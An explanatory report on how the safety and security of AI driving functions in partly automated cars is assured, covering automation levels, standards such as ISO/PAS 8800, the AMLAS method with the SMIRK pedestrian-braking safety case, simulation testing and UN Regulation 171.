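# Safety and security assurance of AI driving functions in partly automated cars

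## What a partly automated car does and what must be shown about it

A partly automated car steers, brakes and accelerates while a person supervises it or stands ready to take over. Much of its software was trained on recorded data rather than programmed line by line. One current example is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), now called "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). CNA's *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe* reports that the system handles most driving tasks on highways and city streets under human supervision, and that it relies mainly on cameras and AI, whereas most developers combine several kinds of sensor. BMW and Ford have European approval for narrower systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways.

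Buyers, authorities and other road users have reason to ask whether an AI driving function is safe enough and how hard it is to attack. Both questions are difficult to answer because engineers cannot check a trained program by reading its rules one by one.

### Levels of automation

The common vocabulary comes from *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering society SAE International. The document sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Partly automated cars are at Levels 2 and 3.

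At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. At Level 3 the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over on request. In its approval guidelines, the European Commission expects a Level 3 system to detect its own limits and issue that request early enough for the driver to take over.

The "set conditions" for which the maker designed a function, such as roads, speeds and weather, are called its operational design domain. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives two examples, a feature for freeway traffic jams and another for one particular neighbourhood in good weather. A Level 2 function has limits too, but it may not detect that it has reached them, so the driver has to watch for them. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for Level 2 systems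 that assist with both steering and speed (driver control assistance systems, or DCAS), accepts that such a system may not recognise certain environmental conditions.

A level applies to the feature in use, so the same car can run at Level 3 in a motorway jam and at Level 2 an hour later in town. It also describes the role a person is supposed to play. Under SAE's definitions, a driver who stops watching the road still has the driver's role but is neglecting it. The label "Level 2" therefore doesn't show whether drivers actually supervise the car, so that needs separate evidence.

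Level 2 now matters most in practice. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from this year's revised 7 Series and that Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025. S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its system from the S-Class and EQS too. The German systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather at up to 60 km/h on approved motorways. Liability is also a factor, because the manufacturer is liable while Level 3 is active, whereas at Level 2 responsibility stays with the driver.

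### One second at Level 2

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway with a Level 2 function engaged, and a lorry is stopped at the back of a queue 150 metres ahead. The car covers about 28 metres each second, and in that time the processing chain from camera to brakes runs many times.

First, a camera delivers an image to the software as a grid of brightness and colour values. A neural network reduces the grid to a much shorter description: the lane markings and a stationary lorry in the car's own lane, roughly 150 metres ahead. This network is a learned component, a part of the driving software whose behaviour comes from training on data. Typically, developers run such a network on a great many images in which people have marked the vehicles, and an algorithm adjusts its numerical weights until the output matches the marks. Because nobody writes explicit rules for recognising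 a lorry, engineers cannot trace a missed lorry to a faulty line of code.

Further software works out where the car is on the road and predicts how other road users will move. These steps often contain learned components too. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes predictors that combine one type of network for map images with another for the past movements of each road user. A planner then chooses a path and a speed. Here it should keep the lane and brake. Stopping within a distance *d* from a speed *v* requires a steady deceleration of *v*²/(2*d*). For 100 km/h and 150 metres, this is about 2.6 m/s², which is fairly gentle braking. Finally, a controller converts the plan into a steering angle and a brake command.

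If the perception network misses the lorry, no later component can correct the error, because the planner works from a description of an empty lane. The car holds its speed, and the braking needed to avoid a collision grows harder. A little over two and a half seconds later, the required deceleration passes 5 m/s², the value UNECE Regulation 171 uses to define a risk of imminent collision. Within that time the driver has to notice that the car isn't braking, even though at first it looks exactly like a car that is about to brake.

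Driver monitoring uses sensors and software to judge whether the driver is attentive and able to take over. According to the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, the monitoring in Tesla's system checks whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether the hands are free to grip the wheel. The system warns an inattentive driver and, if the inattention persists, locks the driver out of the function for a while. UNECE concedes that such monitoring detects only physical signs and cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the road. It also expects that the better a system works, the more its driver will trust it and the less closely the driver will supervise it.

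### Modular designs and end-to-end networks

The chain above is a modular design, which engineers summarise as "sense, plan, act". Each module passes the next a result that a person can read. An engineer can compare the list of detected objects with what was on the road, and can give the planner a correct list to see whether it brakes. After a failure, engineers can use the records to find where the error entered.

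An end-to-end network is a single trained network that replaces the chain and turns camera images into a driving path or control commands. *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), a presentation by two RDW staff members, describes it as a large machine learning model that takes in sensor data and outputs the actuator signal. The network computes millions of intermediate numbers between input and output, but none of them has to represent "lorry" or "150 metres". Developers can train the network to output a list of objects alongside the path, which helps, but the path need not depend on the list.

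*AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental body, splits the driving software of highly automated vehicles into localisation, scene understanding, path planning, control and interaction with the user. It calls for tests of each function, and of the overall behaviour, in simulation, in controlled environments and in real traffic. With an end-to-end network, examiners can fully test only the overall behaviour in this way, because there is no separate planner to test. Gouweleeuw and Mostert name two further obstacles under Regulation 171. Developers sometimes cannot practically hold such a network to specific numerical limits, and traditional test methods have problems with repeatability.

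The modular design is only partly transparent, however. Engineers can inspect what passes between modules, but the modules can also be learned, and each learned module is opaque on the inside. Engineers also cannot certify a network once and reuse it freely. Ullrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general network to a particular task, changes its weights and so makes earlier validation obsolete. They do not expect formal proofs of safety for systems this complex at this stage, and argue instead for evidence from data, including continuous checks on whether the inputs on the road still resemble those in training.

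### Three sources of harm

Go back to the lorry, and let the car fail to brake. There are three quite different reasons why that might happen.

A part may fail, for example when the camera loses power or the brake controller's processor develops a fault. Engineers have long experience with such failures and usually handle them with self-diagnosis, redundancy and a safe fallback.

A hazard can also arise when nothing is broken, because the function as designed is not good enough for the situation. This is called a functional insufficiency. For example, low sun behind a lorry may wash out the camera image, so that the network, though working as trained, classifies the lane as clear. Self-diagnosis that looks only for broken parts will not detect this. *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), a statement by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns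 for road safety, describes a US investigation into a hazard of this kind. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, is examining whether Tesla's system fails to detect degraded camera vision or to warn the driver of it. The investigation is still open, so it has not established that the system has this flaw.

The third possibility is an attacker, who might break into the car's internal network and suppress the brake command. An attacker could also, without touching the car, fix a printed pattern to the back of the lorry to make the neural network misidentify the lorry. An input deliberately altered to cause such an error is called an adversarial example.

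Each source has its own engineering standard: ISO 26262 for failing parts, ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies and ISO/SAE 21434 for attacks. The table adds the other documents that matter most for partly automated cars. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) summarises the scope of ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083.

| Document | What it covers |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Functional safety: hazards from electrical and electronic parts that malfunction |
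| ISO 21448 | Safety of the intended functionality: hazards from functional insufficiencies |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles, including threat analysis and risk assessment |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI elements in road vehicles |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Development and validation of automated driving systems, with a focus on Levels 3 and 4 |
| UN Regulation 155 | Cybersecurity of vehicle types, and the carmaker's cybersecurity management system |
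| UN Regulation 156 | Software updates, including over-the-air updates, and the carmaker's processes for managing them |
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping at Level 3, at up to 130 km/h |
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver control assistance systems (Level 2) |

The ISO documents are voluntary, although carmakers and authorities rely heavily on them. The UN regulations are conditions for approval in the countries that apply them, and they keep changing. For example, the first series of amendments to Regulation 171 took effect on 26 September 2025 (UNECE, *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas*, 2025).

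The printed pattern on the lorry fits this scheme badly because it is an attack in which nobody breaks into the car's systems. The weakness is in what the network learned, as it is with the low sun. Cybersecurity engineers and perception engineers may therefore each regard the case as the other group's problem.

### Approval before sale, or correction afterwards

Europe and the United States differ on when an outside authority checks the evidence. In the European Union, a vehicle needs type approval, which an authority grants before sale after checking the vehicle type or system against regulations. RDW issues about 50,000 such approvals a year for vehicles and components. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies its own product, and the authority checks it once the vehicle is in use. If NHTSA finds a safety defect, it can press for a recall. For software, a recall often means an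 over-the-air update, which the car receives by radio link.

Prior approval gives an authority leverage to change a product. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* reports that Tesla's software let drivers set a speed as much as 50% above the limit, and that a compromise with Germany reduced the margin to 10%. Prior approval also creates a difficulty when a technology does not fit the rules. Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858 provides an exemption for such technologies. The manufacturer must explain why the technology is incompatible with existing requirements, describe measures that ensure at least equivalent safety, and present test results that prove it.

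RDW approved Tesla's system by this route on 10 April 2026, at first for the Netherlands only. Other states may recognise the approval nationally, and nearly a dozen have. Approval across the Union needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the committee meeting for a possible vote moved from 1 to 15 December. ETSC objects that the committee meets in private and that Europe has no equivalent of the American crash investigators to examine the system once it is in use. The second objection is stronger, because an approval is based on what an authority could foresee. RDW does monitor the system, and its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* notes that Tesla must report every month instead of once a year.

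RDW stresses that cars in America and Europe run different software versions, which are not comparable one to one. If so, the American safety record, good or bad, does not by itself show whether the European version is safe.

### Safety cases and kinds of evidence

Whether a system is safe enough depends on what it is compared with, and the sources use different comparisons. Article 39 compares a new technology with the requirements it is exempt from. ITF discusses comparing systems with human drivers, but warns that such simple metrics raise practical problems in certification. RDW compares Tesla's system with other assistance systems, and its wording has changed. When explaining the April approval, RDW called the system "safer" than the others; after a parliamentary debate in June, it called the system "at least as safe". The claim that the system is safer needs more evidence than the claim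 that it is at least as safe.

Engineers set out such claims in a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the stationary lorry, the top claim might be that the car does not hit standing vehicles on motorways in daylight. Beneath it come narrower claims, for instance that the network detects lorries far enough away, that the software notices when glare blinds the camera, and that a driver can still intervene. Each calls for its own support, and no single method can supply it all:

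- Design arguments address why anyone should expect the function to be safe, given how its makers specified, trained and checked it.
- Tests before approval establish whether the function performs as claimed in the situations that the testers chose. For Tesla's system, RDW cites more than 3,000 hours of its own testing and data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe.
- Do supervising drivers notice a failure, and do they react in time? Experiments with drivers deal with that.
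- Attack experiments probe whether an outsider can make learned perception go wrong, and how much effort and luck it takes.
- Cybersecurity audits examine whether a carmaker has working processes for finding and handling threats. Whether those processes reach the learned components is a further question.
- Bench measurements show what a security measure or a software update does to the function, for example whether it delays a brake command.
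- Investigations of crashes and defects reconstruct what went wrong in particular cases, including cases that nobody had thought to test.
- Crash rates bear on whether cars with the function crash more or less often than comparable cars without it. RDW reports about 24 million kilometres on Dutch roads since approval "without any relevant incidents", but its explanation neither defines "relevant" nor gives a figure for comparable cars over the same distance.

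## Safety arguments made at design time

Developers need a reason to expect that a function will be safe before anyone has driven far with it. For ordinary car software, they follow ISO 26262 and rely on traceable requirements, code review and test coverage. None of these methods works on the inside of a trained network, so developers have had to look for substitutes.

### Why ISO 26262 stops at the network

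A hand-written brake controller might be required to request full braking when the time to collision falls below a set value. An assessor can trace that requirement to a few lines of code and then to their tests. A colleague can check the code for mistakes, and a tool can list the branches that the tests have run, which reveals any they missed.

Nobody can write a complete specification for the requirement "detect pedestrians". It should cover a person in a wheelchair, a child in a carnival costume and someone half hidden behind a suitcase, but exclude a life-sized poster. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, call the difference between what people intend and what they can write down a "semantic gap". Developers often use training data in place of the missing specification, which is convenient but works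 least well for rare events such as accidents.

Code review fails because the network's behaviour comes from its weights, and the program a reviewer can read only multiplies and adds. The pedestrian detector described below is a small network, but it has about 7.5 million weights in 191 layers. Code coverage also fails because almost every image passes through the same operations, so a single test picture can run nearly all the code.

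Testers of ordinary software save effort by testing one value from each range of inputs that the program treats alike. With a neural network, nobody knows where those ranges lie. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) explain in *What's Really Different with AI?* that networks are so nonlinear that a slight change in the input can change the output a great deal. A correct output for one image is therefore weak evidence that the output for a nearly identical image will be correct.

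ISO 26262 still covers the camera's power supply, the processor and the brakes. Safety evidence for the neural network has to come from data because, according to Ullrich and colleagues, many of the assumptions about the world that engineers used to write down are now implicit in the training images.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 as a publicly available specification (PAS), a document that ISO can issue ahead of a full standard. It applies to parts of a vehicle that use an AI model, defined as a model for which human knowledge does not completely define how it gets from input to output. This definition includes neural networks and some older expert systems, but excludes programs that only follow fixed rules.

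Developers who follow the document identify which properties of the AI element safety depends on, such as robustness to small changes in the input, and set requirements for the training and test data. They also write an assurance argument, which connects the evidence to a claim of safety, and keep monitoring the element's performance after release.

The document's process starts only after someone has analysed the hazards of the whole vehicle and written requirements for it. Developers must then be able to trace those requirements down to the network, but Nolte and colleagues find no specific method for doing so.

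### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS, the method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, is older than ISO/PAS 8800 and gives more practical help. It too starts from vehicle-level safety requirements that others have written. It is mainly for networks that developers train on labelled examples before release, and it has six stages. The guidance uses a pedestrian crossing as an example:

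1. Scoping. Engineers assign part of a vehicle-level requirement to the learned component, still without any machine-learning terms: 50 metres before a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near it, in their correct position. If a second sensor or a human driver provides a backup, this is where engineers take it into account.
2. Safety requirements. They translate the assignment into something measurable, for example that the component notices a person with an accuracy of at least 93%, whatever the person's pose.
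3. Data management. They specify data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and collect three separate sets for development, internal tests and verification.
4. Model learning. They train the network, record why they made each choice, and test it on the internal set.
5. Model verification. They test it again on data that had no influence on the training.
6. Deployment. They build the network into the vehicle system, run the whole in realistic scenarios and log its errors.

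Each stage ends with a template argument, a diagram of claims and sub-claims to which developers add their own evidence. If a network fails verification, developers may have to go back and collect new data or rewrite the requirements. Hawkins and colleagues also warn that nobody can measure risk directly on a model. For example, misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph and misreading it as 70 mph each count as one error, although the second is far more dangerous.

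Stage 3 requires a fixed set of labelled pictures. Reinforcement learning has none, because the program learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for good results. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the three data sets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. The four data properties become requirements for the simulator. For example, it must reproduce real dynamics (accuracy) and cover the whole operating environment (completeness).

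The requirements also change, because a single steering command is rarely safe or unsafe in itself and engineers have to judge a sequence of actions. In the worked example, a small simulated delivery vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and keep the probability of hitting an obstacle to 0.1, presumably as a maximum. These figures would be unacceptable for a car, but they apply to whole missions, which is how people on the road experience risk.

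### SMIRK: from the hazard to the network

The fullest public example of the method is SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for pedestrians. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, data and safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They believe this is the first complete and transparent safety case for a learned component in driver assistance. SMIRK is a Level 1 system because it only brakes. It exists only in a simulator, and the team warns against ever using it in a real vehicle. Its learned component is still relevant here because Level 2 functions also need to find pedestrians in camera images.

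A radar detects an object ahead. If the car would reach the object in less than four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network, which draws a box around any pedestrian it finds. A second network checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images, and hand-written rules reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in the air. If the first network finds a pedestrian and both checks pass, the car brakes at full force.

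The operational design domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a steady speed below 15 km/h.

The team identified two vehicle-level hazards. The first is that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian. This can easily be fatal, but the team rated it as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. That rating depends on the driver being attentive, which cannot be taken for granted at Level 2. The second hazard is that the car brakes hard for no reason, which can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it.

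One safety requirement covers both hazards. The car must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" requires the learned component to identify pedestrians whenever the time to collision is under four seconds, and the "only if" requires it to reject objects that don't resemble the training data. The team then expressed these requirements as numbers, and the table lists the main ones with the results on the verification data.

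| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The 93% figure comes from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues report validating it for SMIRK, first in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests, but they do not derive it from a tolerable number of collisions.

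### The data and the results by subgroup

Twenty data requirements follow, sorted by the four AMLAS properties. For example, the images must show the road from the position of the car's camera, and they must include pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres. The data must represent women, men and children fairly. The boxes that mark pedestrians may be at most 10% larger than necessary.

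To meet these requirements, the team scripted 4,928 simulated scenes with pedestrians and 100 with plain shapes such as cones and cubes. The simulator offered eight human figures, and the team used different ones for training and final verification. They trained the detector on a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business casual. For the final verification, engineers who had taken no part in developing the network used a businesswoman, a construction worker and a child, and the detector had not been given images of a child before that test.

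On these new figures the detector alone produced too many false detections. The team had set its confidence threshold to give 0.1% on images of the familiar figures, and it gave 0.21%. With the monitor added, SMIRK met every limit in the table. The published counts also allow a comparison of miss rates by group, here at all distances:

| Group in the verification data | Images | Missed by detector alone | Missed with monitor |
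|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 67,569 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Man (construction worker) | 67,609 | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Child | 67,534 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Running pedestrians | 56,846 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Pedestrians at the edge of the image | 1,031 | 16.0% | 21.9% |

Of the 4,329 misses of the child with the monitor, 4,035 lie beyond 80 metres, where a child is only a few pixels tall and the numerical limits no longer apply. Within 80 metres the miss rate is 0.6%. People entering or leaving the picture are harder to detect, and they matter a great deal in real traffic because someone stepping into the road often enters the picture from the side.

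### The out-of-distribution monitor

The jump in the construction worker's row comes from the monitor. SMIRK uses an autoencoder to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike those a learned component was trained on. This network compresses a picture to about a thirtieth of its size and then rebuilds it. Because it was trained only on familiar pictures, it rebuilds those well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the difference between the original and the copy exceeds a threshold, SMIRK rejects the detection and does not brake.

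At first the team fed the whole image to the autoencoder, which showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog. But a cone on the road changed too little of the image to stand out from the background, so the final version uses only the part of the image inside the detector's box. The team also switched it off for objects closer than 10 metres, where its results were unreliable.

The monitor rejected all the plain shapes, as the team intended, and cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23. However, missed pedestrians over the same distance rose from 210 to 2,972. All of the additional misses were within 50 metres of the car, and about 92% of them involved the construction worker, probably because the autoencoder was trained on three adults in everyday clothes and working clothes differed too much from theirs. Borg and colleagues publish the counts without remarking on this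 pattern, which matters because road workers are among the people a car should expect to meet on a country road.

Any monitor that can raise false alarms will sometimes block a function that is working correctly. Here, a false alarm can mean that the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian. The monitor also can't find a pedestrian the detector has missed, because it acts only after a detection. Recognizing when the camera's view has become too poor (degradation detection) is a separate task, and is the one at issue in NHTSA's Tesla investigation.

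### From missed frames to missed people

Most of these figures are per image, but a pedestrian's encounter with a car spans many images. Inferring per-encounter figures from per-image ones is less straightforward than it looks.

At ten images a second, 1,000 encounters with people lasting four seconds each produce 40,000 images. A detector that misses 2% of them misses 800. If the misses are scattered, hardly any encounter loses more than an image or two, and the car brakes a fraction of a second late at worst. If they are bunched, the same 2% miss rate can mean that the detector misses all 40 images in each of 20 encounters, and the car fails to brake for those 20 people.

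Real misses tend to bunch, because successive images are nearly the same. If poor light or unusual clothing defeats the network in one image, it will probably do so again a tenth of a second later. The SMIRK data show how strong this effect is. With the monitor, the component missed 2,972 of 152,186 pedestrian images within 80 metres, so the miss rate *p* is 1.95%. If the misses were independent, the probability of two or more in a run of five images would be

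1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ − 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴ ≈ 0.37%.

Borg and colleagues counted 2.3%, about six times as many. The gap is even wider for the detector alone. Independent misses would produce about three such runs in the whole verification set, but the team found 201.

The requirement on runs of five images is a good attempt to deal with this problem, but its wording doesn't match its test. As written, it allows 1% of runs to have more than one miss, while the test allowed 3%. The detector alone would meet either limit, but with the monitor 2.3% of runs fail, so SMIRK meets only the looser one. Borg and colleagues do not explain the difference.

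SMIRK also follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so an object that the monitor rejects once stays rejected whatever later images contain. The rule suits a road on which only one object can appear at a time, and it helps prevent braking for cones. But if the monitor mistakenly rejects a person in even a single image before the brakes come on, SMIRK will not perform emergency braking for that person, so a rare error can decide the whole encounter.

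The team ran 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, chosen so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once, and then repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK began to brake at the first possible moment in all 25, but two still ended in a collision. In one of these, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second when it hit her.

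### Can the argument be complete and still empty?

Borg and colleagues acknowledge several limits in their work. The simulator contains only scripted objects, so the network's data include very few things that are not pedestrians. All human figures share one radar signature, and all plain shapes share another. The detector isn't designed for people who are sitting or lying on the road. The safety case excludes deliberate attacks because ISO 21448 does. The team has not systematically analysed which parts of the argument would hold for a real car, though it expects the data and deployment stages to change most.

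A more general objection to safety cases of this kind is that developers can complete the template without showing that the system is safe. SMIRK gives this objection some support, since its written argument for each stage is little more than a list of the documents that the stage produced. The collision at 15.99 metres per second counts as a passed test because the criterion was that SMIRK should begin to brake. Hard braking in the second or so before impact would normally reduce a car's speed by several metres per second, so an assessor would want to know why this car lost almost no speed. The borrowed 93% limit is another example, since meeting a limit proves little if nobody has connected it to harm.

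Defenders of safety arguments usually reply that the argument at least exposes its assumptions, and Hawkins and colleagues designed their templates to make assumptions, trade-offs and uncertainties explicit. SMIRK supports this reply. Outsiders can find the mismatch between 1% and 3%, or the rejected construction worker, only because the team published its requirements next to its counts. They can also check the distance of 80 metres, which fits a car at 70 km/h, since it covers 78 metres in four seconds. But if a pedestrian runs towards the car at 15 km/h, the two are four seconds apart at about 94 metres, where no numerical requirement applies. This gap is harmless at these speeds because the car can stop in much less than 80 metres, but a similar gap might be dangerous on a motorway.

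This defence works only if somebody independent reads the case and has the data to check it. Making the case explicit helps much less if only its developers have read it. Independent review is far from certain in industry. Borg and colleagues found companies so worried about liability that the team had to obscure which partner had contributed what.

The objection about unknown situations is harder to answer. Simon Burton and B. Herd set out in 2023 how uncertainty enters a safety argument, and Nolte and colleagues build on their account. The world is complex and partly unpredictable, the sensors observe it imperfectly, and the system draws conclusions from incomplete information. A learned component adds doubts about whether the data cover the possible inputs and whether the measured performance can be taken at face value. The safety claim is therefore uncertain too. Engineers can reduce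 this uncertainty, but they cannot eliminate the part that comes from the open world.

The SMIRK case does not estimate how likely the system is to meet unknown situations that lead to hazardous behaviour, although ISO 21448 says developers should. Its simulated world contains only what the team put there, so it has hardly any such situations, and SMIRK cannot show how to make the estimate. The 1.95% miss rate applies to three human figures on an empty road, and measuring it more precisely would not show how well the system detects a wheelchair user at dusk. An explicit argument can record this uncertainty as an open assumption, which is better than hiding it but does not show how large it is. Burton evidently doesn't see the problem as a reason to give up on structured arguments, since he also helped extend AMLAS to reinforcement learning.

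### Specifying what the vehicle should do

Nolte and colleagues think much of the difficulty has less to do with AI than people assume. A hand-written driving program would also meet situations its developers had not foreseen. They therefore want engineers to first specify safety in terms of the vehicle's behaviour, without reference to the technology inside, and only then ask what a network must contribute.

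In one example, a pedestrian is hidden between two parked vehicles on a city street and is about to step out. The car behaves hazardously if it follows the lane too fast to slow down in time. The mistake is in the specification, which omits hidden areas where a person might be. A better pedestrian detector would not remove the hazard, because the pedestrian may not be visible until the last moment. Once engineers add hidden areas to the specification, they can require the car to respond to pedestrians who may be there. This in turn lets them require that the learned component's training data contain labelled hidden areas.

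The SMIRK requirements could not have revealed this hazard because they cover only people the camera can see. That is reasonable in SMIRK's empty landscape, but it would be a serious omission for a Level 2 function in a city, where a detector could meet every limit on its miss rate while the car drove too fast past parked vans. The case for specifying the car's behaviour is even stronger with an end-to-end network, which may have no separate pedestrian detector whose miss rate could be measured.

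The proposal is less developed than SMIRK. The street example is hypothetical, and Nolte and colleagues call their approach a starting point that still needs refinement and validation. The hardest step is deriving a pass mark for a network from a vehicle-level goal, such as preventing collisions with pedestrians. Researchers are still working on a method for this, and until they have one, developers will have to justify figures like SMIRK's 93% case by case.

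## Tests in simulation, on the track and on the road before approval

Before an authority approves a driving function, testers put the car, or a simulation of it, into selected situations. The authority cannot wait for ordinary traffic to produce every dangerous situation, and a written safety argument cannot replace seeing the function at work. The usefulness of the results depends on which situations are selected, how good the simulation is and, at Level 2, what the testers assume about the driver.

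### How testers choose scenarios

A scenario is a short sequence of events in traffic, such as another car cutting in from the next lane. Testers first describe it in words. They then list the quantities that can vary and give each a range, such as a gap of 5 to 60 metres and a closing speed of up to 15 metres per second. Each test run uses one exact value from each range. Ten values for each of six quantities give a million possible runs for this one manoeuvre.

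Physics helps to thin them out. Suppose the car that cuts in holds its speed. If the gap is *d*, the closing speed is *v* and the brakes take effect after a delay *t*, avoiding a collision requires a deceleration of

*v*²/(2(*d* − *vt*)).

At a closing speed of 10 m/s and with a half-second delay before braking, a car with a gap of 25 metres can avoid a collision by braking gently at 2.5 m/s². With a gap of 12 metres, it must brake at about 7.1 m/s², well above the 5 m/s² that marks a risk of imminent collision in UN Regulation 171. With a gap of 5 metres, it cannot avoid the collision because it uses up the whole gap before it starts to slow down. The informative tests are those between the easy cases and the impossible ones. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems, bases its standard on a model of a competent and careful human driver, and the system should avoid the collisions that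 this driver would avoid.

No such formula predicts whether a neural network will detect a car. It may detect the car in one cut-in and miss it in another with the same gap and speed, only because the car is a different colour or the sun is at a different height. Test scenarios are often taken from crash records, but these mostly show where people fail, and a network can fail where people have no trouble. Testing every pair of listed conditions, as the SMIRK team did, takes less effort than testing every combination, but it cannot reveal a problem with a condition that nobody listed.

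### Simulating rare events

Tests of extreme cases are good at finding faults, but they don't show how often those faults would cause a crash in traffic, because testers choose the cases for their difficulty.

Suppose a car using the function collides in one of every million cut-ins. If engineers simulate cut-ins as they occur in traffic, they need about 100 million runs to estimate that rate to within roughly 10%. Suppose also that collisions happen only when the gap is under 10 metres, that one cut-in in 10,000 is that tight, and that 1% of the tight ones end in a collision. Engineers can then simulate only tight cut-ins and divide the collision rate they find by 10,000. They reach the same precision with about 9,900 runs.

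This method is called importance sampling. In general, the estimated collision rate after *n* runs is

*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *I*(*xᵢ*) · *f*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*).

Here *I* is 1 if run *i* ends in a collision and 0 if it does not, *f* is the probability of scenario *xᵢ* in real traffic, and *q* is the probability that the engineers picked it. The ratio *f*/*q* corrects for the fact that they deliberately favored dangerous scenarios.

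Engineers can guess where the danger lies in a single cut-in, but in a longer drive among many vehicles it depends on a sequence of manoeuvres and is much harder to guess. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues trained the simulated vehicles around the test car to make dangerous moves when these mattered most, and cut uneventful moments from the training data. They then drove a real automated vehicle on test tracks while feeding simulated traffic to its software, and reported that the evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with natural traffic.

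Importance sampling requires *q* to be above zero wherever a collision can happen. Suppose the function in the example also fails to detect a certain white trailer at a comfortable gap of 40 metres, which causes one further collision per million cut-ins. Engineers who simulate only tight gaps will report half the true rate and see no sign of the error in their results. They could reserve 1,000 of 10,000 runs for natural traffic, but the chance of encountering the trailer collision in those runs is about one in a thousand. Importance sampling is therefore a very efficient way to measure dangers that engineers already suspect, but it helps much less with the unexpected failures to which learned components are prone.

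At Level 2, the collision rate also depends on how the driver reacts, which simulation alone cannot establish. Almost any function will look safe if the simulated driver always brakes within a second, and unsafe if the driver never brakes.

### Checking the simulator

Regulation 171 permits simulation as part of the evidence, and UNECE has an annex on judging the credibility of the "virtual toolchain". UNECE's general guidance for automated vehicles lists five things to examine: what the simulation can do, how closely it reproduces measurements, how sound its code and data are, how competent its users are, and whether it fits its purpose.

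The basic check on a simulator is to run the same scenario in it and on a track. If the real car brakes 1.2 seconds after a cut-in and the simulated one after 0.9 seconds, the simulation is too optimistic. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the real car gets three metres closer to the other vehicle before it brakes. Engineers need to set the acceptable error before they see the results, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons why a discrepancy doesn't matter. Matching results on a dry road in daylight are no evidence that the simulator is accurate on ice.

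Cameras make simulation harder because a synthetic picture can look convincing to people and still lack the noise or glare that affects a neural network. One way to check for this is to rebuild a recorded scene in the simulator and compare what the network detects in the recording and in the simulated version.

Engineers rely on simulation most for situations that are too dangerous to stage, which are also the situations where they can least check it against reality. Track tests with soft dummies and foam cars help, but a foam car is an unusual object for a network trained on real cars.

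### What UN Regulation 171 requires

The older UN rules for steering assistance prescribed a particular test for each function. For DCAS, UNECE chose more general methods. The manufacturer declares how the system works and what its limits are, and the authority uses this to decide what to check. The evidence comes from an audit of the manufacturer's documents, physical tests on a track and on public roads, and the manufacturer's monitoring of cars in use. UNECE expects this combination to make up for not testing many situations directly.

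The wording of a requirement determines how strictly examiners can apply it. A requirement worded "the system shall" must be met in every relevant test, while "shall aim to" allows for circumstances in which the system cannot meet it. UNECE uses "shall be designed to" where examiners can verify the design more easily than the performance, for example by analysing the control strategies. Requirements of this third kind suit a planner with readable rules, but they are the ones an end-to-end network fits worst.

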